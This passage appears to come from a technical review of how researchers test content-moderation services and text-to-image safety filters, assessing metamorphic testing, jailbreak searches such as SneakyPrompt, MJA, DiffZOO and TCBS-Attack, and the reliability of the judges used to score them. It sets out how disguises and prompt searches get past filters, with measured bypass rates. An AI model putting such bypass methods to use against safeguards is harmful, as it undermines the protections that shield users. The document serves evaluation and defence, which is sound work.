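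## Testing moderation services with altered copies of harmful content

Metamorphic testing needs one query per test case, while Occam sends a speech service as many as 30,000 queries to produce one recording. The tester takes harmful content that a moderation service already flags, alters it without changing what it means to people, and sends the altered copy. If the service allows the copy, the tester counts an error. The test uses only the service's verdict and involves no optimisation, because the verdict doesn't affect what the tester sends next.

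The method comes from software testing, where a tester often doesn't know the correct output but does know how two outputs should relate. For example, someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest distance between two towns, but if every road is two-way, the planner should find the same distance in both directions. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For a moderation service, the relation is that a harmful item and its altered copy should get the same verdict.

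### The error finding rate

Suppose a text filter blocks messages about cats, and it flags 80 of 100 test messages. The tester sets aside the 20 that it missed, misspells "cat" in the other 80, and sends them again. If the filter now allows 20 of the 80, the error finding rate is 25%:

$$\text{error finding rate} = \frac{\text{altered copies that the service allows}}{\text{altered copies sent}}$$

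This is a bypass rate for copies of content that the service flagged. It measures filter misses only if the copies are still harmful. If the misspelling had made eight of the messages unreadable, and the filter allowed all eight, the true figure would be 12 out of 72, or 17%.

The rate also leaves out harmful content that the service missed before any alteration. A filter that flags only the most blatant messages could therefore have a low error finding rate and still be a poor filter.

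### From text to images and sound

One line of research has applied this method to three media, beginning with text in *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Three people read 2,000 messages from collections of real tweets, spam, shop reviews and Chinese posts, and judged 1,476 of them harmful and 121 of those deliberately disguised. The researchers sorted the disguises into eleven kinds, of which six change characters, four change words, and one surrounds the message with harmless text. Their program, also called MTTM, applies most of these to words common in harmful messages but rare elsewhere.

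The second program, OASIS, tests how moderation services handle text inside images, which they must read before classifying it. For OASIS, Wang, Huang and colleagues (*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, 2023) collected 5,000 images from four social media platforms and found 240 that were harmful and disguised. They derived 21 kinds of alteration, of which five change the characters, seven the layout, and nine the finished picture.

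*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to speech with a program called MTAM. MTAM alters recordings in 14 ways, based on 2,000 clips from video and messaging platforms. Five are basic changes to the sound signal, seven combine basic changes, and two change how the speaker pronounces or paces the words. The test recordings were synthetic speech. Most of the services seem to moderate a transcript of the recording.

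*Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, 2023) describes a related project that spreads the harmful meaning across a combination of media.

### Checking that the copies are still harmful

In all three studies, people rated a sample of the altered copies from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the content was harmful.

| Test | Copies rated | Raters | Average rating for harm |
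|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM | 1,100 sentences | 2 | 4.51 |
| OASIS | 210 images | 20 | 4.46 |
| MTAM | 2,000 recordings | 3 | 4.91 |

These high averages don't show how many copies had lost their meaning. If the raters in the MTTM study had given every copy either a 5 or a 1, an average of 4.51 would mean that about 12% of the copies had become clearly harmless. The same average could come from slight doubts about many copies. Copies that have lost their meaning are probably more likely to pass the filter, so they could make up a larger share of the errors than of the sample.

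The averages also combine all kinds of alteration. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one kind in OASIS makes content hard for people to read until they undo the alteration with photo-editing software. The commercial services had error rates of 86% to 100% on that kind.

### Highest and typical error rates

MTTM's headline error rates reach 83.9% for Google's Perspective service, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei, though its detailed results include a rate of 52.2% for Baidu. Each rate is for one kind of alteration and one type of content. The averages below cover all the published rates for single kinds of alteration.

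| Service | Content | Flagged before alteration | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Abuse | 80% | 56% | 83.9% |
| Google | Sexual | 31% | 27% | 51.6% |
| Baidu | Abuse | 65% | 18% | 38.0% |
| Baidu | Spam | 28% | 35% | 52.2% |
| Baidu | Sexual | 59% | 26% | 42.4% |
| Huawei | Abuse | 39% | 46% | 77.4% |
| Huawei | Spam | 29% | 49% | 82.5% |
| Huawei | Sexual | 55% | 33% | 49.3% |

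One of the eleven kinds produced no errors on any service, and including it would lower these averages slightly. Rates also varied widely within a service. Baidu allowed none of the copies with added symbols that don't belong to the language, probably because it removes such symbols before classifying the text.

Google's service appears to catch a smaller share of altered sexual messages than of altered abuse, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it handles sexual text much better. The service flagged only 31% of the sexual messages before alteration, and the alterations got an average of 27% of those through, which leaves about 23% of the whole set flagged. The same calculation for abuse gives about 35%. Both figures assume that messages the service missed unaltered would also pass after alteration.

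The choice of starting content also complicates comparisons between services. Baidu and Huawei received the same 1,515 abusive messages in Chinese, but Baidu flagged 985 and Huawei flagged 598, so their error rates were measured on different sets of messages. Google's tests were in English. A tester could make a fairer comparison by using only messages that every service flags.

A service's highest error rate for any kind of alteration tends to rise as a test includes more kinds, even if the service stays the same. With the 21 kinds in OASIS, each of the five commercial services (Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent) had an error rate of 100% for at least one kind. The same services had detected an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images.

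Many of the kinds of disguise with high error rates are also rare. Seven of the 21 kinds each appeared in only one of the 240 disguised images. The most common kind appeared in 46% of them, and it produced errors on Google's service for only 6% of abusive messages. Google's highest error rate for abusive messages was 100%. Its average across all kinds was 56% unweighted, and 35% when each kind was weighted by how often people had used it.

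The weighted average better reflects the disguises already in circulation, as far as 240 images can represent them. The maximum is more relevant to a determined uploader, who can try several disguises and keep using the one that works.

### Error rates for audio

The summary of the MTAM study gives error rates of "up to" 38.6% for Gladia, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent. But these figures are averages in the results section, and individual rates reach 100%. The table shows the average of the published rates, with the highest in brackets.

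| Service | Language | Insults | Sexual content | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | English | 35% (85%) | 35% (97%) | Not tested |
| AssemblyAI | English | 16% (75%) | 16% (76%) | Not tested |
| Baidu | Chinese | 36% (100%) | 31% (98%) | 38% (100%) |
| Nextdata | Chinese | 19% (97%) | 14% (60%) | 14% (97%) |
| Tencent | Chinese | Not tested | 46% (97%) | 46% (100%) |
| Academic model | English | 31% (97%) | 52% (100%) | Not tested |

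Averages calculated from the detailed results differ somewhat from the published ones, most of all for Tencent.

One of the alterations that combine basic changes had the highest or joint highest rate in nine of the twelve results for commercial services. Raters gave the altered recordings 4.29 out of 5 for how recognisable they were, but this is an average over all kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show whether people could still follow the speech after this one.

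Some of the samples were very small. Wang and colleagues list 33 starting recordings for Tencent's spam test, but all but one of the published rates are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests they used only 13. If so, a rate of 100% means 13 errors out of 13, which could easily happen if the true rate were 85%.

### Retraining on the errors

Developers can add the altered copies that fooled a model to its training data, correctly labelled, and retrain it. Wang and colleagues tried this with an abusive-text classifier built on BERT, an open language model, adding 300 altered messages to about 15,000 ordinary ones. Error rates for the different kinds of alteration ranged from 12.0% to 76.2% before retraining and from 0% to 5.9% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed (91.5% before, 91.2% after).

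Retraining worked less well for images and sound than the studies' summaries suggest. The OASIS summary reports a fall from 100% to 6%, but this is for one kind of alteration. Across all kinds tested, the rates after retraining ranged from 4% to 36%. The MTAM summary gives a rate of nearly 0%, but most rates for individual kinds were between 0% and 15%, and one was 40%. The researchers could not retrain the commercial services because that requires access to the models.

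All three studies tested the retrained model on the same kinds of alteration it had trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) better tests whether the protection carries over to new kinds. The researchers retrained a BERT spam detector on two kinds of alteration, tested it on seven others, and compared it with a version trained on all nine.

For the five kinds of altered message most similar to the training examples, the detector retrained without them came within 2.3 percentage points of the one retrained with them. However, the original detector already caught at least 94% of these messages, so retraining had little room to improve it. Messages that replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets were a more informative test. The original detector caught 41.3% of them, the version retrained without such messages caught 79.7%, and the version retrained with them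 caught 99.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without training on this kind of message.

Other studies found less benefit from training on altered content. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, trained detectors of abusive text on one kind of alteration at a time. Each detector did well on its own kind but poorly on most of the others, often no better than guessing. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), detectors usually did worse when the researchers mixed two kinds of alteration, even if the detector had trained on one of them. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also concludes that such training mostly protects against attacks the model has seen. MTTM's low rates after retraining are therefore unlikely to hold for very different alterations.

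Retraining can also make a model less accurate on unaltered text. In one experiment in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), accuracy on such text fell by 6.1 points for one model and 10.9 for another. That experiment used one altered text for every three unaltered ones, while the MTTM study used about one for every fifty, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

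### Fixed alterations compared with search

Wang and colleagues also ran two search methods against their text classifier. The searches reached error rates of 65.0% and 47.8%, but took 605 and 73 times as long as MTTM. On the same classifier, MTTM's kinds of alteration averaged 56%, between the rates of the two searches. The researchers instead compare the searches with rates above 85% for most of MTTM's kinds, which appear to come from a different model.

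An experiment on audio compared MTAM with the Boundary Attack. MTAM's error rates were 57.2% on an English model and 41.4% on a Chinese one, against 35.0% and 29.9% for the Boundary Attack. But the Boundary Attack was limited to ten queries, far fewer than it normally needs. The comparison therefore shows that fixed alterations do better with very few queries, but not which method would find more errors with a higher limit.

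A search can also find failures that nobody expected, because it can try changes that no person has used. A fixed set contains only disguises that its creators found or thought of. Starting from real posts reduced this problem in these three tests, but their samples probably contained few disguises that platforms were already good at removing, and none that people invented later. A provider can also train on a published set, and a low error rate on that set is then weak evidence about any other alteration.

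The main advantage of a fixed set is that testers can send it to several services and repeat the test years later. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, used the same design on current image services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They started with 1,000 pornographic images, kept those that each service flagged, and applied seven simple alterations. For the three alterations with no adjustable strength, the services' error rates ranged from 0.8% to 44.0%. The highest rate was Amazon's, and the same alteration produced rates of 6.3% for Google and 8.1% for OpenAI.

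The other four alterations can be made strong enough to leave the picture unrecognizable. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum structural similarity between the copy and the original. Calculating this takes much less work than asking people, but it doesn't show whether the copy is still harmful.

They also tested OpenAI's service on a collection of hateful memes, where the three fixed alterations had error rates of 13.6% to 21.5%. The service doesn't check images for hate, so it must have flagged the original memes for something else, such as violence. These rates are therefore poor evidence of how well it detects hateful memes.

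For text, some weaknesses seem to have lasted. When Kang and colleagues tested Google's Perspective on nine kinds of alteration, its accuracy averaged 64.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was lowest, at 50.9%, on a kind of alteration similar to the one that had caused its 83.9% error rate in the MTTM study three years earlier. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeated an earlier set of attacks on hate-speech detectors, found almost no change in Perspective. Attacks on OpenAI's newer moderation model succeeded about five percentage points less often than attacks on the model it replaced.

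## How reliable the scores are

Every success rate in this field depends on the method used to judge whether an output was harmful. The table compares the methods used in seven groups of tests.

| Test | Judge during the search | Judge of the final results |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian red teaming on Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion's own filter | The same filter |
| SneakyPrompt | CLIP similarity to the original prompt | The target's verdict, plus FID |
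| RPG-RT | NudeNet and a scoring model | NudeNet |
| AUTEUR | Two audio-language models | A third audio-language model |
| Boundary Attack and its successors | Size of the change to the picture | The same measurement |
| Occam | Exact transcript, and distance from the original | Signal-to-noise ratio, plus listeners for a sample |
| MTTM, OASIS and MTAM | None | People, for a sample of the copies |

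Generator outputs are harder to judge than the altered copies of known content in the last three rows, because every output is new and a program has to judge thousands of them.

### What automatic judges miss

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,432 prompts covering 14 types of harm. People noted what made each resulting picture harmful, such as a visible weapon or a company's logo. The researchers then ran several automatic judges on the pictures, including LAION's detector, Q16 and a small vision-language model (a language model that can also read images). They gave the vision-language model either a general definition of the type of harm or a description of the specific thing to look for.

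| Type of harm | LAION's detector | Q16 | Vision-language model, general definition | Vision-language model, specific description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.8% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Weapons and conflict | 2.6% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
| Blood | 2.2% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Illegal trade | 22.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Company logos | 0.3% | 0.2% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
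| Average of all 14 types | 17.1% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

A judge can be excellent at detecting one type of harm and nearly useless at detecting another. For example, a tester who used LAION's detector to look for violent pictures would wrongly conclude that almost every generator was safe.

The specific description helps a lot, but the 91.8% is limited evidence of accuracy. The test pictures appear to have all been harmful, in which case a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The model with 3 billion parameters also beat larger versions, which scored 76.5% and 89.5%. It may be a better judge or may just answer "yes" more often, and only a test that includes harmless pictures could show which. Testers also need to know in advance what harm to expect before they can write a specific description. That suits a search that starts from a harmful request, but not one that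 explores a pool of everyday prompts.

### When harmful outputs are rare

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and 20 of them (2%) show a cat. A cat detector catches 90% of the cats and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures. It flags 18 pictures with cats and 49 without, so only 27% of its 67 positives are correct. A tester relying on the detector would report that 6.7% of the pictures show a cat, when the true rate is 2%.

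If half of the 1,000 pictures showed cats, 95% of the same detector's positives would be correct. A judge that is reliable in one study may therefore be much less reliable in another where harmful outputs are rarer.

Looking for filter misses makes the problem worse. Suppose a filter blocks 16 of the 20 cat pictures and nothing else. The detector would flag about 3.6 of the four remaining cats, on average, and the same 49 pictures without cats. Only about 7% of the apparent filter misses would be real. (If the filter and the detector tend to make the same mistakes, the filter will remove some of the false alarms too, but the detector will also overlook more of the real misses.)

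### How a search collects mistakes

A search can help with this problem because it looks for outputs that the judge scores highly, which raises the share of harmful ones. But it can't distinguish a mistaken high score from a correct one, so it pursues both.

Suppose the detector mistakes foxes for cats. In a random sample of prompts, foxes are too rare to matter much. But once a search has found one fox picture with a high score, it will try similar prompts. The cat filter correctly allows foxes, so these prompts keep scoring high. The search could end with a long list of fox prompts and a reported success rate close to 100%.

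Random mistakes also add up. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless picture, and the mistakes are independent, a program that makes 60 harmless pictures for one request has a 95% chance of at least one false positive. A program that stops at the first positive would record that mistake as a success.

Judging a new picture made from the winning prompt would expose most random mistakes, but the same detector would still mistake the fox for a cat. Finding that kind of mistake requires a person or a judge that wasn't used in the search.

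### Checking SneakyPrompt's successes by hand

SneakyPrompt stops when a picture's CLIP similarity to the request is at least 0.26. That score measures whether the picture resembles the request, not whether it is harmful. Zheng and colleagues, who developed JANUS, note that a picture of a clothed person can score highly against a request for a nude one, because most of the content matches.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *TokenProber*, measured how often this happens. They ran SneakyPrompt on three open generators with five filters, using about 325 prompts that all five filters blocked. They then looked at the pictures generated from the prompts SneakyPrompt reported as successful.

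| Generator | Reported successes with no harmful picture (average) | Range across the five filters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34% | 31% to 38% |
| Dreamlike | 51% | 42% to 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 60% | 47% to 71% |

The average over all three generators is 49%. The paper's text also gives figures of 34% and 66%. The 34% matches the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used in SneakyPrompt's own tests, but the 66% doesn't match the average for any of the three generators.

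The threshold of 0.26 probably rejects good pictures as well. Wang and colleagues report average similarities of 0.22, 0.29 and 0.23 for the unaltered prompts in their three collections. If the two studies' versions of CLIP are comparable, many pictures that show exactly what the prompt describes would score below the threshold.

False successes also end the search too early. Wang and colleagues gave SneakyPrompt a stricter rule that counted a success only if the target's filter allowed the picture and a separate detector flagged it. The share of prompts with a confirmed harmful picture rose from 18% to 26%, because the program kept searching when it would previously have stopped. The average number of queries rose from about 9 to about 44, so the original rule had understated how many queries the method needs.

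Wang and colleagues confirmed a harmful picture for 33% of the prompts in SneakyPrompt's own collection, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own filter. The SneakyPrompt paper reports a bypass rate of 100% for that filter. The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues also call theirs a bypass rate, but it requires a harmful picture, which makes it an attack success rate. They also left out prompts that any of the five filters had allowed.

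Their own method, TokenProber, uses the stricter rule, and only about 4% of its reported successes had no harmful picture. Part of this advantage probably arises because TokenProber starts from harmful prompts and tries to preserve the meaning of their most explicit words, so most of the pictures that get through are likely to be harmful anyway. Two of the paper's authors checked the pictures, and they were comparing SneakyPrompt with their own system. Still, they report no unresolved disagreements, and a few borderline pictures could not explain a false-positive rate of a third to a half.

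Bayesian red teaming had a similar problem. In Lee and colleagues' check of its chatbot results, the raters confirmed only 58.5% of the positives.

### Different detectors, different winners

Quaye and colleagues used three detectors to compare their expanded set of prompts with three alternatives. One was the set of 1,000 human prompts they had started from. Language models wrote the other two, one using only the human examples and the other using only the list of strategies.

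| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| From human examples only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| From strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| From both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

The prompts written from strategies alone rank first on NudeNet and last on Stable Diffusion's filter. Both tools mainly detect sexual content, so a difference in the content they detect does not easily explain the reversal. Quaye and colleagues conclude that their combined method is the most consistent, but it ranks last on two of the three detectors.

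NudeNet's results have another oddity. In the expanded set, it flagged 36% of the pictures from sexual prompts and 31% of those from prompts about bias, but a nudity detector is unlikely to find nearly as much nudity in both. NudeNet labels individual body parts, and the tester chooses which labels count as harmful, so a broad choice could explain the similar rates.

Even studies that use the same detector may use it differently. In their tests of MIND, Yang and colleagues counted only five NudeNet labels, all for exposed body parts. For violence, they raised Q16's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.9 because it was flagging too many harmless pictures. Anyone comparing their violence results with those of a study that kept the usual threshold would underestimate MIND.

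### Allowed is not the same as harmful

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, report the bypass rate separately from the attack success rate, so the difference is easy to see. Their method, MJA, uses language models to describe a harmful subject indirectly. They tested MJA and six other methods on DALL-E 3 with 40 requests, ten for each of four types of harm. They used a detector and a vision-language model to judge the pictures.

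| Method | Allowed by DALL-E 3 | Harmful, according to the detector | Harmful, according to the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJA | 95% | 63% | 78% |
| SneakyPrompt | 73% | 40% | 55% |
| PGJ | 55% | 43% | 45% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53% | 45% | 50% |

SneakyPrompt got many more prompts past the filter than Ring-A-Bell, but it produced fewer harmful pictures according to the detector. SneakyPrompt was slightly ahead when the vision-language model was used instead. With 40 requests, a gap of five percentage points is only two requests, so the order of the lower three methods is uncertain, though MJA's lead is much clearer.

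SneakyPrompt's success rate of 40% or 55% is also far above the 0.72% and 4.67% it achieved on DALL-E 3 in the JANUS and RPG-RT studies. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. The RPG-RT study mainly tested requests for nudity, while three-quarters of the requests here were for violent, disturbing or illegal content, which services may block less strictly.

MJA's results also vary. Its developers report that it produced harmful pictures for 68% of sexual requests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with both a text classifier and an image detector switched on. When Yang and colleagues ran MJA on version 1.5 with only the text classifier, it succeeded 24% of the time. Both teams used requests from a public collection called I2P, but Yang and colleagues chose only those with a high nudity score.

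### Testing several methods on the same filters

A shared test removes many of these differences. In October 2025, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compared five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same prompts, filters and judge. The filters were a word list, a text classifier, LAION's detector and Q16.

No method was best against every filter. MMA, which builds prompts out of invented words, did well against the word list and worst against the text classifier. The methods that use language models to write fluent prompts, especially MJA, did well against the text classifier. All five methods succeeded more often against the image filters. The benchmark's first author also led the work on MJA, so this comparison is less independent than it could be, but the pattern makes sense because a word list can't block words that aren't on it.

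A high success rate against an image filter may show little about the attack method, because the original prompts may often get through anyway. The unmodified prompts about weapons produced a harmful picture 84.6% of the time with no filter and 81.6% of the time with LAION's detector as the filter. It is more useful to report how much a method raises the success rate above that of the unmodified prompts.

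Scores also depend on the starting prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran several prompt collections on eight open generators, with one picture per prompt and no attack. Detectors flagged 32% of the pictures from I2P, one of the most widely used collections, and 74% of those from T2I-RiskyPrompt. If a starting prompt is barely harmful, a method can reword it perfectly and still be scored as a failure.

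The new collection had an advantage because its creators had already removed prompts that failed on two of the eight generators. Its rate on the other six was still 73%, so this selection explains little of the gap.

### How counting changes the result

The number of pictures per prompt can change a success rate as much as the method does. If each picture from a prompt has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful picture in four is

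$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^4 = 0.59$$

One study could report 20% and another 59% for the same prompt on the same generator.

Generating more pictures per prompt usually raises the success rate less for a whole set of prompts than for a single prompt, because some prompts work often and others never do. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS's success rate was 12.4% with one picture per prompt, 30.8% with four and 43.15% with eight. If every prompt had the same 12.4% chance, the rates for four and eight pictures would have been 41% and 65%. The text filter allowed 94.25% of the prompts. Accurate figures for JANUS can therefore range from 12% to 94%, depending on what is counted.

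Each extra picture also gives the judge another chance to be wrong, which may explain most of the successes that ART's tests recorded for ordinary captions.

The choice of denominator also affects the score. Bayesian red teaming reports the share of all queries that succeed, RPG-RT the share of pictures, and MIND the share of requests for which the search succeeds at least once. MIND can try five prompts in each of ten rounds, so a request can count as a success after 49 failed prompts. MIND's figure is a reasonable measure of what a determined user could obtain, but it is not comparable with RPG-RT's, which is closer to the chance that one attempt will work.

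Both ways of counting are valid. A platform worried about a patient attacker needs to know how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, while one worried about ordinary users needs to know the success rate per picture. Readers can't convert between the two, even roughly, without the number of pictures per prompt and attempts per request.

### Agreement with people

Several recent studies report that their automatic judges agree well with people, which is some reason to trust their results. These include the studies of AUTEUR (88.9% agreement) and TokenProber, as well as *T2VSafetyBench*, which reports good agreement on temporal risk in videos.

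These checks cover limited samples. AUTEUR's listeners heard clips from only two open sound generators. The TokenProber check covered three open image generators, with prompts that were harmful from the start. It included only reported successes, so it can't show how many harmful pictures the judge missed. Agreement in *T2VSafetyBench* was also much weaker for disturbing content.

High agreement can also come from the base rate. If people call 90% of clips harmful and a judge flags 90% of them at random, the two will agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 89% on such a sample is only a modest improvement over chance.

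In the tests of ADVPIE on open models, the success rates based on human judgments were far lower than those from two of the three automatic judges.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard. Quaye and colleagues argue that what counts as safe depends on a person's values and experience, so no single definition can cover everyone. In one of their examples, a generator given the prompt "Friday Prayers" drew only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. Each picture is harmless by itself, and the stereotype appears only across the whole set. A person or an automated judge scoring one picture at a time would miss it.

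### Content that testers may not generate

For some kinds of content, most clearly sexual imagery of children, testers can't check the scores because making the test images is a crime. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. US federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and as of 2025 it had no general exception for safety testing.

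In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would allow authorised testers to check AI models for this risk. Ministers could designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse imagery from the internet. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

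This permission applies only to designated organisations. The power needed an Act of Parliament and then a designation, so the announcement alone did not change the law. An independent researcher without a designation is still subject to the ordinary offences.

Published success rates for "sexual content" do not show how well a service blocks sexual imagery of children. A service could block one reliably and the other poorly, and an unauthorised tester cannot lawfully generate images to measure the difference.

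An automated search also carries a legal risk, because a search that rewards nudity could drift towards prompts that produce illegal images, and the program can't check what a picture shows until the generator has made it. Removing prompts that refer to children or age before sending them reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a generator can add details that aren't in the prompt.

Developers can test a prompt filter more safely by disconnecting the generator, so that a missed prompt produces a log entry but no picture. Someone testing a closed service from outside can't do this, so if the filter misses a prompt, the service will try to make the picture.

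## What is lost when the target answers only yes or no

A verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if "blocked" and "allowed" are equally likely. If the filter allows a share $p$ of a tester's queries, the average information per verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When a filter blocks 99% of queries, a yes-or-no answer carries an average of 0.08 bits of information. Most of that information comes from the rare "allowed" answers, which carry 6.6 bits each, while each "blocked" answer carries about 0.01. A score rounded to one decimal place, like the ones Google returns for Imagen, has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits.

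### Searching blind

A blind search sends random candidates and does not use earlier answers to choose later ones. If each query succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ queries on average, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ queries is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Average queries to a first success | Queries for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
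| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

At a 1% success rate, a tester who stops after the average of 100 queries still has a 37% chance of having found nothing.

By the same formula, if 1,000 random queries produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That bound applies only to queries drawn the same way, not to a directed search. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, random replacement words took an average of 1,094 queries to succeed. If every try had the same odds, a tester who sent 1,000 such queries would find nothing about 40% of the time, even though SneakyPrompt's learned search got past the same filter in fewer than ten.

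### The flat region

Directed searches need to know which changes help. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, describe a standard way to estimate this without access to the model. The program takes an input $x$, moves a small distance $\mu$ forwards and backwards along a random direction $u$, and compares the target's two responses $f$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

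Suppose a cat filter returns scores of 0.84 and 0.82 for the two probes, and $\mu$ is 0.1. The estimated slope is (0.84 − 0.82)/(2 × 0.1) = 0.1, so the cat score rises along $u$ and the program should go the other way. If the filter returns only verdicts, both probes come back "blocked", which counts as 1, and the estimate is (1 − 1)/0.2 = 0. Averaging over more directions doesn't help, because every term is zero until a probe crosses the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack and its successors avoid this problem by starting from a picture that already has the wrong label.

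*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to turn labels into a rough score. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and counts how many get the desired label. If 15 of 50 copies do, the score is 0.3. If a slightly different picture gets 20 of 50, its score is 0.4, and the program can keep changing the picture in that direction. Far from the boundary, all 50 copies get the same label and the score stays flat, so this search also starts from a picture that already has the desired label.

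Researchers measured how much the lack of scores hindered a testing program on one ImageNet classifier. The program had to make the classifier return one chosen wrong label and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

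Removing all the scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold. Most of the increase came at the last step, when removing the top label's score raised the median 54-fold. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the method's default as 50 noisy copies per estimated score, which would account for nearly all of the 54-fold rise.

The gap depends heavily on the method. *Guessing Smart*, released later in 2018, reports success with labels alone in fewer than 15,000 queries. ADBA later averaged fewer than 700 queries, but on other classifiers and with an easier goal (any wrong label).

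### DiffZOO: a gradient from returned pictures

The flat region is harder to avoid with prompts because there is no halfway point between two words. In *DiffZOO*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that estimates gradients for prompts. They call it purely black-box because it uses neither the generator's internals nor its text encoder.

DiffZOO assigns each word in the prompt a probability of being replaced and assigns weights to 20 possible substitutes. It samples prompts from these, sends them to the generator, and scores the resulting pictures with its own harm detector. It then nudges the probabilities and weights up and down and applies the two-point formula to the detector's scores. The function $f$ is now the tester's detector applied to the target's picture, so it can take many values even though the target returns no score.

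The detector is useful only if the target returns a picture, because it cannot distinguish between two blocked prompts. The main tests avoided this problem by using six versions of Stable Diffusion with harmful concepts removed or suppressed, which return a picture for every prompt. For commercial services, Dang and colleagues write that refusals made direct measurement impractical, so they used older versions of Stability AI's service and DALL-E 2, with 20 prompts per category.

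They also tested a simpler version, DiffZOO-Lite, which swaps words at random and makes no gradient estimate.

| Target | Category | DiffZOO | DiffZOO-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six altered versions of Stable Diffusion (average) | Nudity | 58.33% | 49.83% |
| Six altered versions of Stable Diffusion (average) | Violence | 93.33% | 80.13% |
| Stability AI | Nudity | 55% | 70% |
| Stability AI | Violence | 70% | 95% |
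| DALL-E 2 | Nudity | 65% | 60% |
| DALL-E 2 | Violence | 85% | 90% |

Random swaps came fairly close to the gradient-based method on the open models and did better in three of the four service tests, although a five-point gap in those tests amounts to a single prompt. They were also much faster, taking 2.2 hours for nudity compared with 40.3. The paper doesn't give query counts, but under its published settings, random swapping tries at most 48 prompts per request, while the gradient estimates alone could take at least 1,920 queries.

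The gradient may have added so little because the nudges are so small, typically around 0.00001. Changing a word's replacement probability by that amount almost never changes the prompt, so most of the difference between two scores would come from randomness in choosing the words and generating the picture.

Berger and colleagues found a similar result with text classifiers that do return scores. With no limits on the wording, their gradient-based search changed the verdict on 97.9% of film reviews, using an average of 118.7 queries and replacing 17.8% of the words. Trying random substitutes and keeping those that improved the score changed the verdict on 98.7% of reviews in an average of 15.9 queries, but replaced 37.5% of the words.

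### TCBS-Attack: searching near the filters' boundaries

*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the search on prompts that might get through with a small change. Its system, TCBS-Attack, keeps a population of ten prompts, replaces words with similar ones, and carries the best ten into the next round. It makes extra attempts with prompts that seem to be just on the blocked side of a boundary.

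To find those prompts, it needs more than a verdict. The image filter is Stable Diffusion's own, and the program reads how far the picture exceeds the thresholds:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{17} \max\big(\text{sim}(e, c_i) - t_i,\ 0\big)$$

The program gives a blocked picture extra attempts if its score is below 0.01 and it is close enough to the intended picture. If two blocked cat pictures score 0.004 and 0.09, only the first can qualify, but an outside tester would see two black images. The program also needs the blocked picture, or at least its embedding, to compare it with the intended one. It receives the prompt filter's result separately, so it can identify which filter blocked the attempt.

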